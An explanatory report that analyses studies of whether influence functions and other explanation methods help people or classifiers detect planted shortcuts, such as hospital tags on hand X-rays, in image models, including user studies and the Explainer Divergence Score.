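Suppose a shortcut model turns each X-ray into an embedding with two numbers, where the first reflects the bones and the second reflects the tag. Tagged training images from before puberty sit at (1, 3), and untagged training images from late puberty sit at (3, 0). The model explains each prediction with the closest training images.

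| Query | Embedding | Distance to tagged images from before puberty | Distance to untagged images from late puberty | Images the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late puberty, tag added | (3, 3) | 2 | 3 | Tagged, from before puberty |
| Late puberty, no tag | (3, 0) | 3.6 | 0 | Untagged, from late puberty |
| Before puberty, no tag | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | Untagged, from late puberty |
| Before puberty, tagged | (1, 3) | 0 | 3.6 | Tagged, from before puberty |

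The late-puberty hand with an added tag gives the best evidence, because its neighbours share its tag but not its class. A user who suspects the tag can make this query by pasting a tag onto a late-puberty X-ray, but she might never find such an image in the data, because the original images show the tag only on hands from before puberty.

For the late-puberty hand without a tag, the explanation shows ordinary neighbours, as it would for a sound model. It is accurate for this prediction because the tag has little effect on it.

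With the untagged hand from before puberty, the user can see that something is wrong, because its neighbours are from late puberty and the model will probably give it the wrong label. But neither the query nor its neighbours have a tag, so the ranking doesn't show her the cause. She might conclude that the model needs more images of young children, and more tagged images of them would only strengthen the shortcut.

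For the tagged hand from before puberty, the explanation method returns tagged hands from the correct class. A careful user may notice the tags, but nothing about the result prompts her to look for a fault.

These outcomes depend on how strongly the model responds to the tag. Let the tag feature have strength $t$ instead of 3. The late-puberty hand with a tag added is then at $(3, t)$, which is 2 away from the tagged images at $(1, t)$ and $t$ away from the untagged ones at $(3, 0)$. The tagged images are closest only if $t$ is greater than 2, meaning the tag has a larger effect than the difference between the bones. If $t$ is 1, the closest images are untagged hands from late puberty, and even the right query fails to reveal the shortcut. The model would still respond slightly to the tag, which could affect its predictions for hands on the border between two classes.

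Influence functions involve more than distance, but the part of the formula that compares embeddings behaves similarly here. For the late-puberty hand with a tag added, the dot product of the embeddings is 3×1 + 3×3 = 12 with a tagged image and 3×3 + 3×0 = 9 with an untagged one. Without the tag, the same hand's products are 3 and 9, so the untagged image has the larger one.

With influence functions, the user also has to check which end of the ranking she is looking at. If she calculates the loss with the query's true label, "late puberty", the tagged images count as harmful, because training on them led the model to give the wrong answer. If she uses the predicted label, "before puberty", the same images count as helpful. A list of only the most helpful examples for the true label could therefore leave out the tagged images, even for the best query.

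The example also shows why the identical class metric improves. Suppose there are three training images from before puberty, with bone features of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.1, and three from early puberty, with 1.8, 2.3 and 2.6. The query is a hand from before puberty with a bone feature of 2.0. A normal model compares only the bones, so the three nearest images are those at 2.1, 1.8 and 2.3. Only one belongs to the query's class, so the metric is 1/3. Now suppose the query and all the training images from before puberty have a tag, and the model responds to it with a strength of 3. Every image from early puberty is now at least 3 away, while the images from before puberty are still within 1.0. All three neighbours match the query's class, and the metric rises to 1.

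Adding a hospital tag to an X-ray doesn't change the bones. The tag separates the classes more cleanly than the bones do, so a model that uses it looks better organised and gives more consistent explanations.

### How likely a user is to find the right query

Adebayo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), describes two ways to look for an unknown shortcut. The user can list possible shortcuts and test each one, which works only if the real shortcut is on the list and the method doesn't raise false alarms about the others. Or the user can inspect explanations for ordinary inputs, which works only if a faulty model's explanations look abnormal on those inputs. The comparison on clean queries suggests that they don't, at least by the identical class metric.

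She might also come across the shortcut by chance. Suppose that 1% of inputs carry it and she examines 50 random queries. The probability that at least one has the shortcut is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

She would need 299 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once. She also has to recognise it. If she notices it in one of every three queries that contain it, her chance of finding it with 50 queries falls to about 15%.

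However, shortcuts aren't always so rare. If every pre-puberty X-ray in the training set has a tag, pre-puberty validation X-rays from the same source should have tags too. If a fifth of the images belong to that class, ten random queries will include at least one tagged image 89% of the time. The cause-for-concern measure uses only clean inputs, so it may understate an engineer's chance of noticing the shortcut when she has a validation set from the same hospital. It fits better when she has only images from somewhere else.

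Still, nearly all the tagged images she sees will be pre-puberty hands, which produce the reassuring explanation in the last row of the table above. To suspect a shortcut, she would have to notice that the tag appears only in this class. She could discover that without any explanation method, by sorting the training images by class and looking through them. The ranking helps only when she goes on to check whether the model uses the tag.

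For that check, Adebayo and colleagues recommend a query that contains the suspected shortcut, but only for visible shortcuts. A user can't easily suspect a blur that she hasn't noticed, though she could include blur in a standard list of image changes to test.

### Limits of the measurements

The finding on clean queries rests on a test that failed to reject a hypothesis, which doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. With 200 queries per model, the size of the hand test set, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level only if the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.136. With 50 queries per model, the threshold is about 0.27.

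These thresholds are high enough to hide a serious fault. Suppose that 20 of the 200 queries are untagged hands from before puberty. For these, the normal model returns only images of the right class and the shortcut model returns none of that class, while the other 180 queries give the same result in both models. The largest difference between the distributions is 20/200 = 0.10, which is not significant, even though the shortcut model's rankings are wrong for every young hand without a tag. A separate test for each class would find the fault. Adebayo and colleagues report only whether the test rejected the hypothesis for each measure. They give no effect sizes, so readers can't judge how close the distributions were.

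The metric counts only classes, so a user could see completely different X-rays from two models with the same score, as long as the classes matched. One set might have something odd in common that a person would notice. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that this summary of the rankings gave no warning. In the same year, Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that existing ways of evaluating explanations for this purpose had serious weaknesses.

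Another difficulty is that Adebayo and colleagues calculated influence using a linear imitation of the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, so a linear fit to the imitation's outputs would leave about a quarter of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained (0.87² ≈ 0.76). Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the original networks relied on the shortcut but did not report spurious scores for the imitations, which might depend on the tag more or less than the originals do.

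The inputs to the linear model are another reason for doubt. Adebayo and colleagues collected embeddings from all the layers of the network and compressed them with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between images. Hanawa and colleagues had found that similarity scores based on all hidden layers joined together barely changed when they replaced a trained network with an untrained one. Influence on a linear model also depends on the weights the model learns, so it wouldn't necessarily fail the same check. But some of the ranking may reflect how similar the X-rays look rather than what the network learned from them, since two X-rays with the same tag look slightly more alike regardless of the model.

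Adebayo cautions that the results may not carry over to other tasks, kinds of data or training methods. His example is Guided Backpropagation, a heatmap method. Replacing the top layers of certain networks with random numbers doesn't change its heatmaps, which suggests that it ignores much of what the network has learned. Yet it was one of the best methods for marking a known shortcut, and it produced the 0.81 for tagged hand X-rays. He also accepts the objection that the inventors of these methods mostly meant them to help people understand individual decisions, not to find faults. He replies that people already use them to find faults, so it is worth knowing whether they work.

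### Related tests on newer models

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a later test with a similar planted shortcut in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The researchers added a patch to a varying share of the training images and used pictures of ships with the same patch as queries. A model that has learned the shortcut labels these ships "dog". As the patch became more common in training, it made up a larger share of the pixels that the method marked as most important in the most harmful training image. This design covers the intermediate shortcut strengths that the cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.1 leave out. But every query carried the patch, so the result applies to confirming a shortcut that is already suspected.

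For language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports a test close to the identical class metric. The researchers expected the most influential training examples for a query to come from the query's own class, but influence functions often failed to find them. They also trained models on data selected with each method. On emotion and grammar datasets, selecting data with influence functions produced worse models than selecting it by embedding similarity, while on a maths dataset the methods did about equally well. An influence ranking with few same-class examples may therefore reflect a weakness of the method, so one can't assume the pattern from the X-ray models would reappear in a language model.

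*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) also uses X-rays with a planted hospital mark, but it doesn't rank training examples. Instead, it estimates how much the image and the text each contribute to a prediction in models that receive both. The text had the larger share (71.7%) when the mark was absent, but the image did when it was present (77.7%). The method compares these shares with those of a reference set of 100 inputs and flags unusual cases.

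A program can run this check on every input, so nobody has to happen to pick the right query. The main difficulty is then false alarms. At one setting, the method wrongly flagged 6.7% of the X-ray inputs that had no shortcut. At that rate, if 100 out of 10,000 inputs had a shortcut, a person would have to sort through about 660 false alarms to find at most 100 real cases.

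## A blinded study with 200 participants

The identical class metric doesn't measure what people would notice in the training examples, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study for their 2022 paper. They showed 200 people the output of image classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut, and asked whether each model was fit to deploy.

### What the participants saw

The models sorted dog photographs by breed. The shortcut models had learned to link a planted signal with one breed, much as the X-ray models had linked it with one age group. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

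Adebayo and colleagues randomly divided the participants into two groups. They told the informed group explicitly about possible shortcuts and told the blinded group nothing about them. Participants saw the model's predictions with one of the following:

- heatmaps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of an image
- concept scores from TCAV, which for dogs covered features such as floppy ears, head type and colour
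- the training examples with the most influence on the prediction
- nothing else (the control condition)

With two groups and two kinds of model, this makes 16 conditions. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Thirty described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 50 reported major familiarity with the field, 47 limited familiarity and 52 none.

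### The ratings

The table gives the median rating in each condition. An asterisk marks a result that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| Shown with the predictions | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, shortcut model | Informed, normal model | Informed, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training examples | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
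| Nothing else (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Influential training examples got a median rating of 3 in all four conditions. For blinded participants, that is one point below the control group on both the normal model and the shortcut model. The examples made people more doubtful about both models, so these ratings would not help anyone choose between the two.

Influence rankings may look odd for any model. Hanawa and colleagues found that the top-ranked example often comes from a class other than the predicted one. Someone shown pictures of other breeds as the explanation for a pug prediction might well rate even a sound model poorly. The participants' written reasons could show whether this happened, but Adebayo and colleagues report only the ratings.

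The informed participants with concept scores were the only group to reject the shortcut model, giving it a median of 2. Their task was probably the easiest. The paper doesn't say whether they saw a score for "tag", but if they did, someone who had heard about tags only had to look it up. With training examples, participants had to notice the tag in several photographs and then work out that it mattered.

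However, informed participants with concept scores also gave the normal model only a 3. The gap between their ratings of the two models was one point, the same as for blinded participants with concept scores and for both groups with heatmaps. They differed from the other groups mainly in rating both models lower. Concept scores are therefore the only method that "worked" if judged by a rating below 3, but not if judged by the gap between the models.

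The control condition suggests that a one-point gap doesn't mean much. Informed participants who saw only predictions gave the normal model a median rating of 3 and the shortcut model a 4, when the normal model should have scored higher. Perhaps the shortcut model made fewer mistakes on the images they saw, or perhaps the medians are noisy.

On the dog photographs, seeing a tag highlighted in a heatmap would also have given participants little evidence of whether the model relied on it. When the shortcut was a tag and the query contained it, the shortcut model's SmoothGrad heatmaps had a similarity of 0.76 to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, and the normal model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73.

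### What the asterisks test

Adebayo and colleagues compared the mean rating in each condition with the control mean. The asterisks most likely refer to this comparison, since the control row has none. Because the test uses means, blinded participants with heatmaps could differ significantly from the control group on the normal model even though both medians were 4.

Let $N$ and $S$ be the mean ratings that people with a certain explanation give to the normal model and the shortcut model, and let $N_0$ and $S_0$ be the control group's mean ratings. The asterisks concern two separate differences:

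$$N - N_0 \quad \text{and} \quad S - S_0.$$

If people can tell the models apart, $N - S$ should be large. To check whether the explanation helped them do so, one would subtract the gap that people find from the predictions alone:

$$(N - S) - (N_0 - S_0).$$

Suppose the control group gives both models a mean rating of 3.8, and people shown training examples give both a mean of 3.1. With 25 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the drop of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.28, so it is significant for both models. But $N - S$ and the second expression are both zero, because the explanation changed the ratings without helping anyone distinguish the models. The blinded results for training examples look like this, with asterisks on both ratings and the same median for both models.

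Adebayo and colleagues also tested, again for one model at a time, whether ratings varied with the type of explanation. The paper doesn't report a direct test of whether participants rated the normal model higher than the shortcut model.

The equal medians are hard to interpret on their own. The ratings 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 both have a median of 3, but their means are 2.2 and 3.8. Participants with training examples might therefore have preferred the normal model by a margin that the medians don't show.

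Informed participants who saw training examples gave the shortcut model a 3, while the informed control group gave it a 4. That drop is in the right direction but wasn't significant, which isn't strong evidence that the examples had no effect. Whether the test could have detected a modest effect depends on the number of people in each condition, which the paper doesn't give. It reports only that some factors varied within participants and others between them. If the groups were equal in size, each condition could have had from 25 to 100 ratings. With 25 ratings per condition and a standard deviation of 1, a difference in means smaller than about 0.57 would not be significant.

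### Which dogs did the participants see?

The biggest gap in the paper's description is that it doesn't say whether the photographs used as queries in the user study contained the shortcut, even though Adebayo and colleagues consider the choice of query critical.

If the photographs had no shortcut, the explanations would mostly not have shown what the informed participants had been warned about, and their median of 3 would be a result of the choice of images. If the photographs did contain the shortcut, the result is much worse for training examples, because people who knew what to look for were shown the evidence and still didn't reject the model.

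The control group, which saw only the predictions, gave the shortcut model a 4, so those predictions probably looked right. If the shortcut were a tag added to images of beagles, the model would usually label a pug with that tag as a beagle, and participants would notice the error. They therefore probably saw few dogs of other breeds with the shortcut, although these queries give the best evidence. Most of the queries they saw were probably dogs without the shortcut or dogs of the marked breed with it, which are less revealing.

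The paper also doesn't specify which shortcut the participants encountered. According to its introduction, concept scores succeed only with visible shortcuts, which suggests the study included at least a tag or stripes. But the paper doesn't report separate medians for each shortcut, so readers can't tell whether a blurred background was harder to spot than a tag.

### Who the participants were

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on these methods "in the hands of a practitioner". Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as practitioners or researchers, and the paper doesn't give their ratings separately. The engineer with the knee X-rays might do better than the typical participant. She could also choose her own queries, add a tag to an image to see what happens, or sort through the training data, whereas the participants judged the explanations they were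 given.

A participant who gave the normal model a 3 wasn't necessarily wrong to hesitate either, because the original data might contain its own shortcuts, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge.

The study still provides some evidence against relying on training examples. If the examples made shortcuts obvious to ordinary users, the blinded participants should have rated the shortcut model clearly below the normal one, but the medians show no sign of this. The evidence about informed users is weaker because the result depends heavily on which images they saw.

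### The 54-person study of heatmaps

The design came from a smaller study in the 2020 paper that also contained the birds-and-dogs test. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells models for classifying animals. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and a heatmap for each, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell.

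The shortcut in this study was easy to notice. Each of the ten breeds had its own background in the training data, such as a canyon for beagles, a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. The participants saw the shortcut model's output for pictures with these planted backgrounds.

The study used three heatmap methods. The simplest shows the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel. The other two were SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

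| Heatmap method | Median, normal model | Median, shortcut model | Mean, normal model | Mean, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With two of the methods, participants rated the normal model about 1.5 to 2 points higher, but with Integrated Gradients they rated the shortcut model slightly higher. The predictions came from the same models in each case, so the heatmaps must have affected the ratings.

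Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people relied mainly on the predictions. This is clearest for the other faults they tested, such as training on random labels or resetting the model's last layer. Models with those faults predicted the wrong breeds, and participants firmly rejected them for that reason. The shortcut model's predictions didn't reveal its fault in this way. Most participants said that its heatmaps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended it.

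The earlier study had no condition with predictions alone, so we don't know what the ratings would have been without heatmaps. The 2022 study added that condition, along with training examples and a comparison between blinded and informed participants. Its blinded participants were less critical of the shortcut model, rating it 3 with SmoothGrad, compared with 2 in the earlier study. It isn't clear why, because the studies also differed in the kind of shortcut and in the participants' experience.

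Adebayo and colleagues also warn that the reliance on predictions may be specific to dog images. Most people can tell when a model calls a pug a beagle, but someone without medical training can't tell when it misreads a knee X-ray.

### Nearest neighbours for judging a single answer

Training examples did better in a study with a different task. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public whether a model's label for an image was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the model's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, by Euclidean distance between embeddings.

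Half of the participants worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories, and half with photographs of 120 dog breeds. In each case, a third of the images were ordinary photographs that the model labelled correctly, a third were ordinary ones that it labelled wrongly, and a third were adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to make the model fail.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet accuracy | Dog breed accuracy |
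|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours had the highest average accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues report that it was significantly higher than in two of the three heatmap conditions, but not significantly higher than with confidence alone. On dog breeds, people shown nearest neighbours were significantly less accurate than people shown confidence alone. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than either group scored on dog breeds.

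The adversarial images explain much of the drop. On ordinary dog photographs, weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur in practice, participants shown nearest neighbours reached 82.88%, the best result of any method. On adversarial images, the neighbours tended to make them accept wrong labels. For example, if the model calls a Bernese mountain dog a Gordon setter, the three closest Gordon setters may look so similar to it that a layperson takes them as confirmation.

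In a follow-up on ImageNet, six machine learning researchers who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, almost the same as the public. Five researchers who saw heatmaps averaged 68.00%. With so few people, this is only weak evidence, but it gives no reason to assume that experts would have done much better with training examples in the 2022 study.

Success at judging labels doesn't imply success at finding shortcuts, or vice versa. Suppose a model has learned to recognise beagles by a tag, and a participant sees a tagged beagle, the label "beagle" and three training images of tagged beagles. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the correct answer would be that the label is right, and the training images would make that answer easier to give. The participant would be marked correct while approving a model that relies on the tag.

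If the query is a tagged pug that the model calls a beagle, the correct answer is "no". The participant can see from the neighbours that beagles look different from the dog in the picture, so they again get full marks without noticing the tag.

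## Training a classifier to read the explanations

The participants in the user study may have failed because the training examples held no sign of the shortcut, or because they missed a sign that was there. Cardozo and colleagues tried to find out which by replacing the participants with a classifier, trained to guess from a single explanation whether it came from a shortcut model or a normal one. They call the classifier's accuracy on explanations from new models the Explainer Divergence Score. Half of the explanations come from each kind of model, so random guessing scores 0.5.

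### What the score measures

Before the classifier receives an explanation, the two kinds of model are equally likely to be its source, so there is one bit of uncertainty. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is how much one explanation reduces that uncertainty on average. It is 0 if both kinds of model produce each explanation at the same rate, and 1 if they never produce the same one.

Suppose the top-ranked training examples include a planted square in 80% of explanations from shortcut models and in 20% of those from normal models. The best rule is to answer "shortcut" whenever there is a square, which is right 80% of the time. About 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain after each explanation, so the divergence is 0.28 bits.

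Cardozo and colleagues show that the classifier's average loss, measured in bits, is

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}} + E,$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the divergence and $E$ is the penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the true ones. If the classifier were perfect, $E$ would be zero and one could read the divergence straight off the loss. The unit would be the same for heatmaps and for training examples, which would make the methods comparable.

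In practice $E$ is often too large to ignore, because there is no limit to how much a confident mistake can add to the loss. Suppose a classifier always gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and is right for 90 explanations out of 100. Each of the ten mistakes costs about 10 bits, so the average loss is about 1 bit and the estimated divergence is about 0, despite the 90% accuracy. Cardozo and colleagues therefore report accuracy, which counts every mistake the same however confident the classifier was.

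Accuracy is easier to interpret than the divergence, but two methods with equal accuracy can differ a good deal in how much information their explanations carry. If 60% of a method's explanations identify the model with certainty and the other 40% are useless, the best classifier is again right 80% of the time (60% plus half of the remaining 40%), but the divergence is 0.60 instead of 0.28.

Statisticians use classifiers in this way to test whether two sets of data differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, explain that accuracy on new data stays near chance if the two sets come from the same distribution, and rises above chance if they differ and the classifier can detect the difference. A score near 0.5 could therefore also come from a weak classifier. A high score is easier to trust, but it shows only that the sets differ, not that they differ in the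 way the experimenter has in mind.

### Squares, stripes and noise in simple shapes

The experiments used two collections of computer-generated images. dSprites contains flat white shapes on a black background, and 3dshapes contains coloured solids in a plain room. The models had to name the shape. In each experiment, Cardozo and colleagues planted one of three shortcuts in one class: a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, or random noise over every pixel.

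For each shortcut, the researchers trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models from different random starting points, for a total of 1,200 models across the two collections. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. They also split the images into separate sets, using 80% to train the models, 14% to train the classifier and 6% for the final test. Because the test used new models and new images, the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising the quirks of particular ones.

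They used the checkpoint version of TracIn to find influential training examples. They compared it with heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and with a concept method, which uses a network's internal activity to estimate whether properties such as a certain shape are present.

| Images and shortcut | Influential examples | Heatmaps | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.715 |
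| dSprites, stripe | 0.881 | 0.831 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.795 | 0.717 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 0.675 | 1.00 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.867 | 0.996 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.703 | 0.987 | 0.569 |

Influential examples did best on dSprites, and heatmaps did best on 3dshapes, where a single heatmap was almost always enough to identify the kind of model. The ranking of the methods therefore depended on the images, and two datasets are too few to show which method is better in general. Influential examples had their lowest score on dSprites for noise, the shortcut that is hardest to see, but their lowest score on 3dshapes was for the square.

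The influence scores are probably not due to chance. Each classifier's test covered only 60 models, and its results on explanations from the same model may be correlated. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to 60 independent guesses. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, random guessing would then score above about 0.61 only one time in twenty. All six influence scores are higher than that. Cardozo and colleagues averaged over five runs and report a 95% margin of error of at most 0.04.

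### Which queries gave the shortcut away

Cardozo and colleagues also split the scores by the kind of query. If the shortcut is a stripe on hearts, for instance, the four kinds are hearts and other shapes, each with and without the stripe. These are the scores for influential examples:

| Images and shortcut | Shortcut's class, clean | Shortcut's class, with shortcut | Other class, clean | Other class, with shortcut |
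|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.860 | 0.887 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.892 | 0.909 | 0.829 | 0.913 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.707 | 0.796 |
| 3dshapes, square | 0.817 | 0.696 | 0.615 | 0.682 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.844 | 0.861 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.908 | 0.887 | 0.645 | 0.627 |

Clean images of the shortcut's own class were the most revealing in four of the six rows, with an average of 0.89. This is probably because a shortcut model draws on different training examples from a normal model when its clue is missing, as with the untagged young hand in the invented X-ray example.

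These queries don't contain the tag, so they may help an engineer who has never heard of hospital tags. But if her own hospital tags every hand from before puberty, she needs X-rays from somewhere else to get an untagged one. If she has labelled X-rays from elsewhere, she may not need an explanation, because a model that relies on the tag will probably get many of those untagged hands wrong, and a table of accuracy by class would show a problem with "before puberty".

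Clean images of other classes averaged 0.75, the lowest of the four kinds but still well above chance. This is the most surprising result in the paper, because the shortcut should not affect these predictions.

### A random explanation as a baseline

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three similarity measures from the X-ray experiment. They set up a small task of telling hearts from ovals, with a stripe planted in one class, and wrote artificial explanations for it by hand.

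If the stripe marks hearts, the "ideal" influence explanation for a shortcut model consists of striped hearts for every query except a clean oval. For a normal model, it consists of images of the correct class. A "noisy" version sometimes uses a random training image instead, and a "random" version always does.

| Artificial influence explanation | Explainer Divergence Score | Cause for concern |
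|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.824 | 0.500 |
| Noisy | 0.668 | 0.712 |
| Random | 0.515 | 0.915 |

A high cause-for-concern value is bad, so the measure does rank the random explanation last. The complaint is that nobody could tell from 0.915 alone that the explanation is worthless. The value isn't even 1, presumably because two small random selections seldom have exactly the same make-up. Even the best possible explanation averages 0.5, because the ideal explanations from the two models are the same for a clean oval (similarity 1) and have nothing in common for a clean heart (similarity 0). To interpret a real method's value, one would first have to work out both ends of the scale for that method. By contrast, the random explanation's Explainer Divergence Score of 0.515 is plainly at chance level.

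The problem looks worse for heatmaps, where the ideal, noisy and random versions had cause-for-concern values of 0.991, 0.993 and 0.996. The measure hardly distinguished a perfect heatmap from pure noise. But Adebayo and colleagues had checked the same image-similarity index on pairs of random images and found values below 0.00023. On clean hand X-rays, three of their four heatmap methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. The index contains small constants that push it towards 1 when pixel values are tiny compared with the range it expects, so the gap may exist because the two groups scaled their heatmaps differently. If so, the 0.996 comes from how the index was applied and doesn't undermine the earlier heatmap results.

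The 0.915 doesn't apply directly to the earlier influence result either. Cardozo and colleagues calculated it with a similarity function they chose, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how far the two models' examples overlap in class and in the presence of the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues had used a significance test on the share of same-class examples. But a similar complaint applies to that test, because random rankings from a shortcut model and a normal model would nearly always pass as identical, just as the influence rankings did on clean queries. The test result therefore doesn't show whether influence functions did better than random.

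### In what sense the shortcut was unknown

The reply's title says that some explanations may be effective for detecting "unknown" shortcuts. "Unknown" can mean that the query lacks the shortcut or that the person reading the explanation doesn't know what the shortcut is.

Cardozo and colleagues covered the first sense well, since the classifier did better than chance on clean queries of every class. But their classifier was not ignorant in the second sense. For each shortcut, they trained it on explanations from 140 correctly labelled models, half of which relied on the same shortcut they then tested. Nobody described the square to the classifier, but 70 labelled models that relied on the square gave it more information than a description would have. They themselves write of a classifier "with sufficient prior knowledge".

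The engineer with the knee X-rays has one model and no labels. To build such a classifier, she would have to train dozens of models that rely on hospital tags, so she would already have to suspect the tags. If she did, she could paste a tag onto some X-rays and calculate the spurious score, which takes much less work.

The experiment shows that the explanation does contain evidence for these images, which answers the first question of this report. It also goes further than the identical class metric could, because a classifier can use anything in the explanation. The earlier finding that shortcut and normal models look alike on clean queries seems to hold for the mix of classes but not for the examples as a whole.

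People may still be unable to learn to find the evidence. Cardozo and colleagues say that the heatmaps for clean 3dshapes images of other classes show nothing obvious that a human could use, although the classifier labelled them almost perfectly. A fairer comparison would let people study labelled explanations from many models of both kinds before testing them on new ones. If they improved, lack of practice was part of the problem in the user study.

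### What else the classifier might have detected

A classifier that separates shortcut models from normal ones may be responding to the models' use of the shortcut or to another difference between the two groups, such as their training images. Cardozo and colleagues describe one dataset with the planted shortcut and one without it. If each model's influential examples came from its own training set, squares could appear only in explanations from shortcut models. A classifier could then score well just by looking for squares, and it would score just as well if the shortcut models had ignored them.

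The cause-for-concern values reported for TracIn are evidence against this. On clean queries they were between 0.970 and 0.991, meaning that the two kinds of model drew on almost the same mix of classes and shortcuts. With three equally common classes, the overlap would have been about 0.67 if squares had appeared on every example of the shortcut's class for one kind of model and never for the other. But it's hard to rely much on these values, because all nine figures for influence on the three older measures are the same for dSprites and 3dshapes to three decimal places. Someone almost certainly copied them from one table to the other.

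The results on clean images of other classes are more puzzling. In the hearts-and-ovals task, the ideal influence explanation scored 0.496 on these images, because an absent shortcut shouldn't affect which examples matter. Real influential examples scored 0.829 on dSprites with the same stripe. A real method can't reveal the shortcut better than the ideal explanation, so the classifier must have used some other trace in the explanations.

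Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a shortcut changes how a model represents unrelated classes. This is plausible, because a model that can recognise hearts by a stripe has less need to learn their outline, which could alter the features it uses for ovals too. The trace would then be a real effect of the shortcut. However, if a legitimate clue made the hearts in one training set easy to recognise, the model might also learn less about outlines, and the classifier might flag it.

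The trace may instead come from the training procedure. Cardozo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each planted signal to make the shortcut models rely on it as much as possible, and any setting that differed between the two groups of models could produce the trace. They report that the scores hold up under other optimisation procedures and network designs. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one design, but a difference between the groups could persist through all of these changes.

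Controls could help show what the classifier is responding to. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether a classifier could tell apart conference papers on different subjects, and as a control they compared papers on Bayesian methods with other papers on Bayesian methods. Their neural-network test wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of the control trials, and it found a difference between Bayesian and deep-learning papers every time. For shortcuts, a useful control would be a third group of models whose training images have the square equally often in every class. These models would be trained on as many squares as the shortcut models, but the square would not help them predict the class. The classifier would be responding to reliance on the square if it labelled these models "normal", and to mere exposure if it labelled them "shortcut".

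Lopez-Paz and Oquab also recommend looking at which cases a classifier gets right with the most confidence and which features it uses. Doing this with the explanations might help people learn to spot a trace they can't currently see.

### Testing on a shortcut the classifier has never met

A stricter test of the claim about unknown shortcuts would be to train the classifier on models with squares and stripes and test it on models with noise. The existing 1,200 models are enough for this test. Success would mean that different shortcuts affect the explanations in a common way, and an engineer could use a ready-made classifier without guessing what her model relies on. A score near 0.5 would mean that the classifier had learned only the effects specific to each shortcut. Transfer from squares to stripes would be weaker evidence than transfer to noise, because squares and stripes are both sharp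 marks in a fixed place. The engineer would also need the classifier to work on a new kind of image, since she can't train hundreds of X-ray models to check one.

Research on deliberate attacks gives some reason for optimism. In a Trojan attack, someone tampers with a model so that it gives a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the input, much as a planted tag leads to "before puberty". *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes a classifier that detects whether a network has such a Trojan. The researchers trained it on many small networks, some clean and some with Trojans from a deliberately wide range of attack settings. They report that it also generalised well to kinds of attack outside that range.

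This is close to the missing experiment, but their classifier examines the network itself, not an explanation of one prediction. It therefore supports the idea that different planted faults have something in common, but not the idea that this common part is visible in influential training examples. If a program can judge the network directly, the main reason to use training-example explanations is that they might help a person identify the fault.

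Even with perfect transfer, the scores are too low to establish whether a particular model relies on a shortcut. Suppose that 5% of models rely on a shortcut and a classifier is right 88.7% of the time for both kinds of model, as with squares on dSprites. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 44 of the 50 shortcut models and about 107 of the 950 normal ones, so only 29% of the flagged models would rely on a shortcut. Combining several explanations from the same model would help, but less so if the classifier tends to make the same mistake about all of them.

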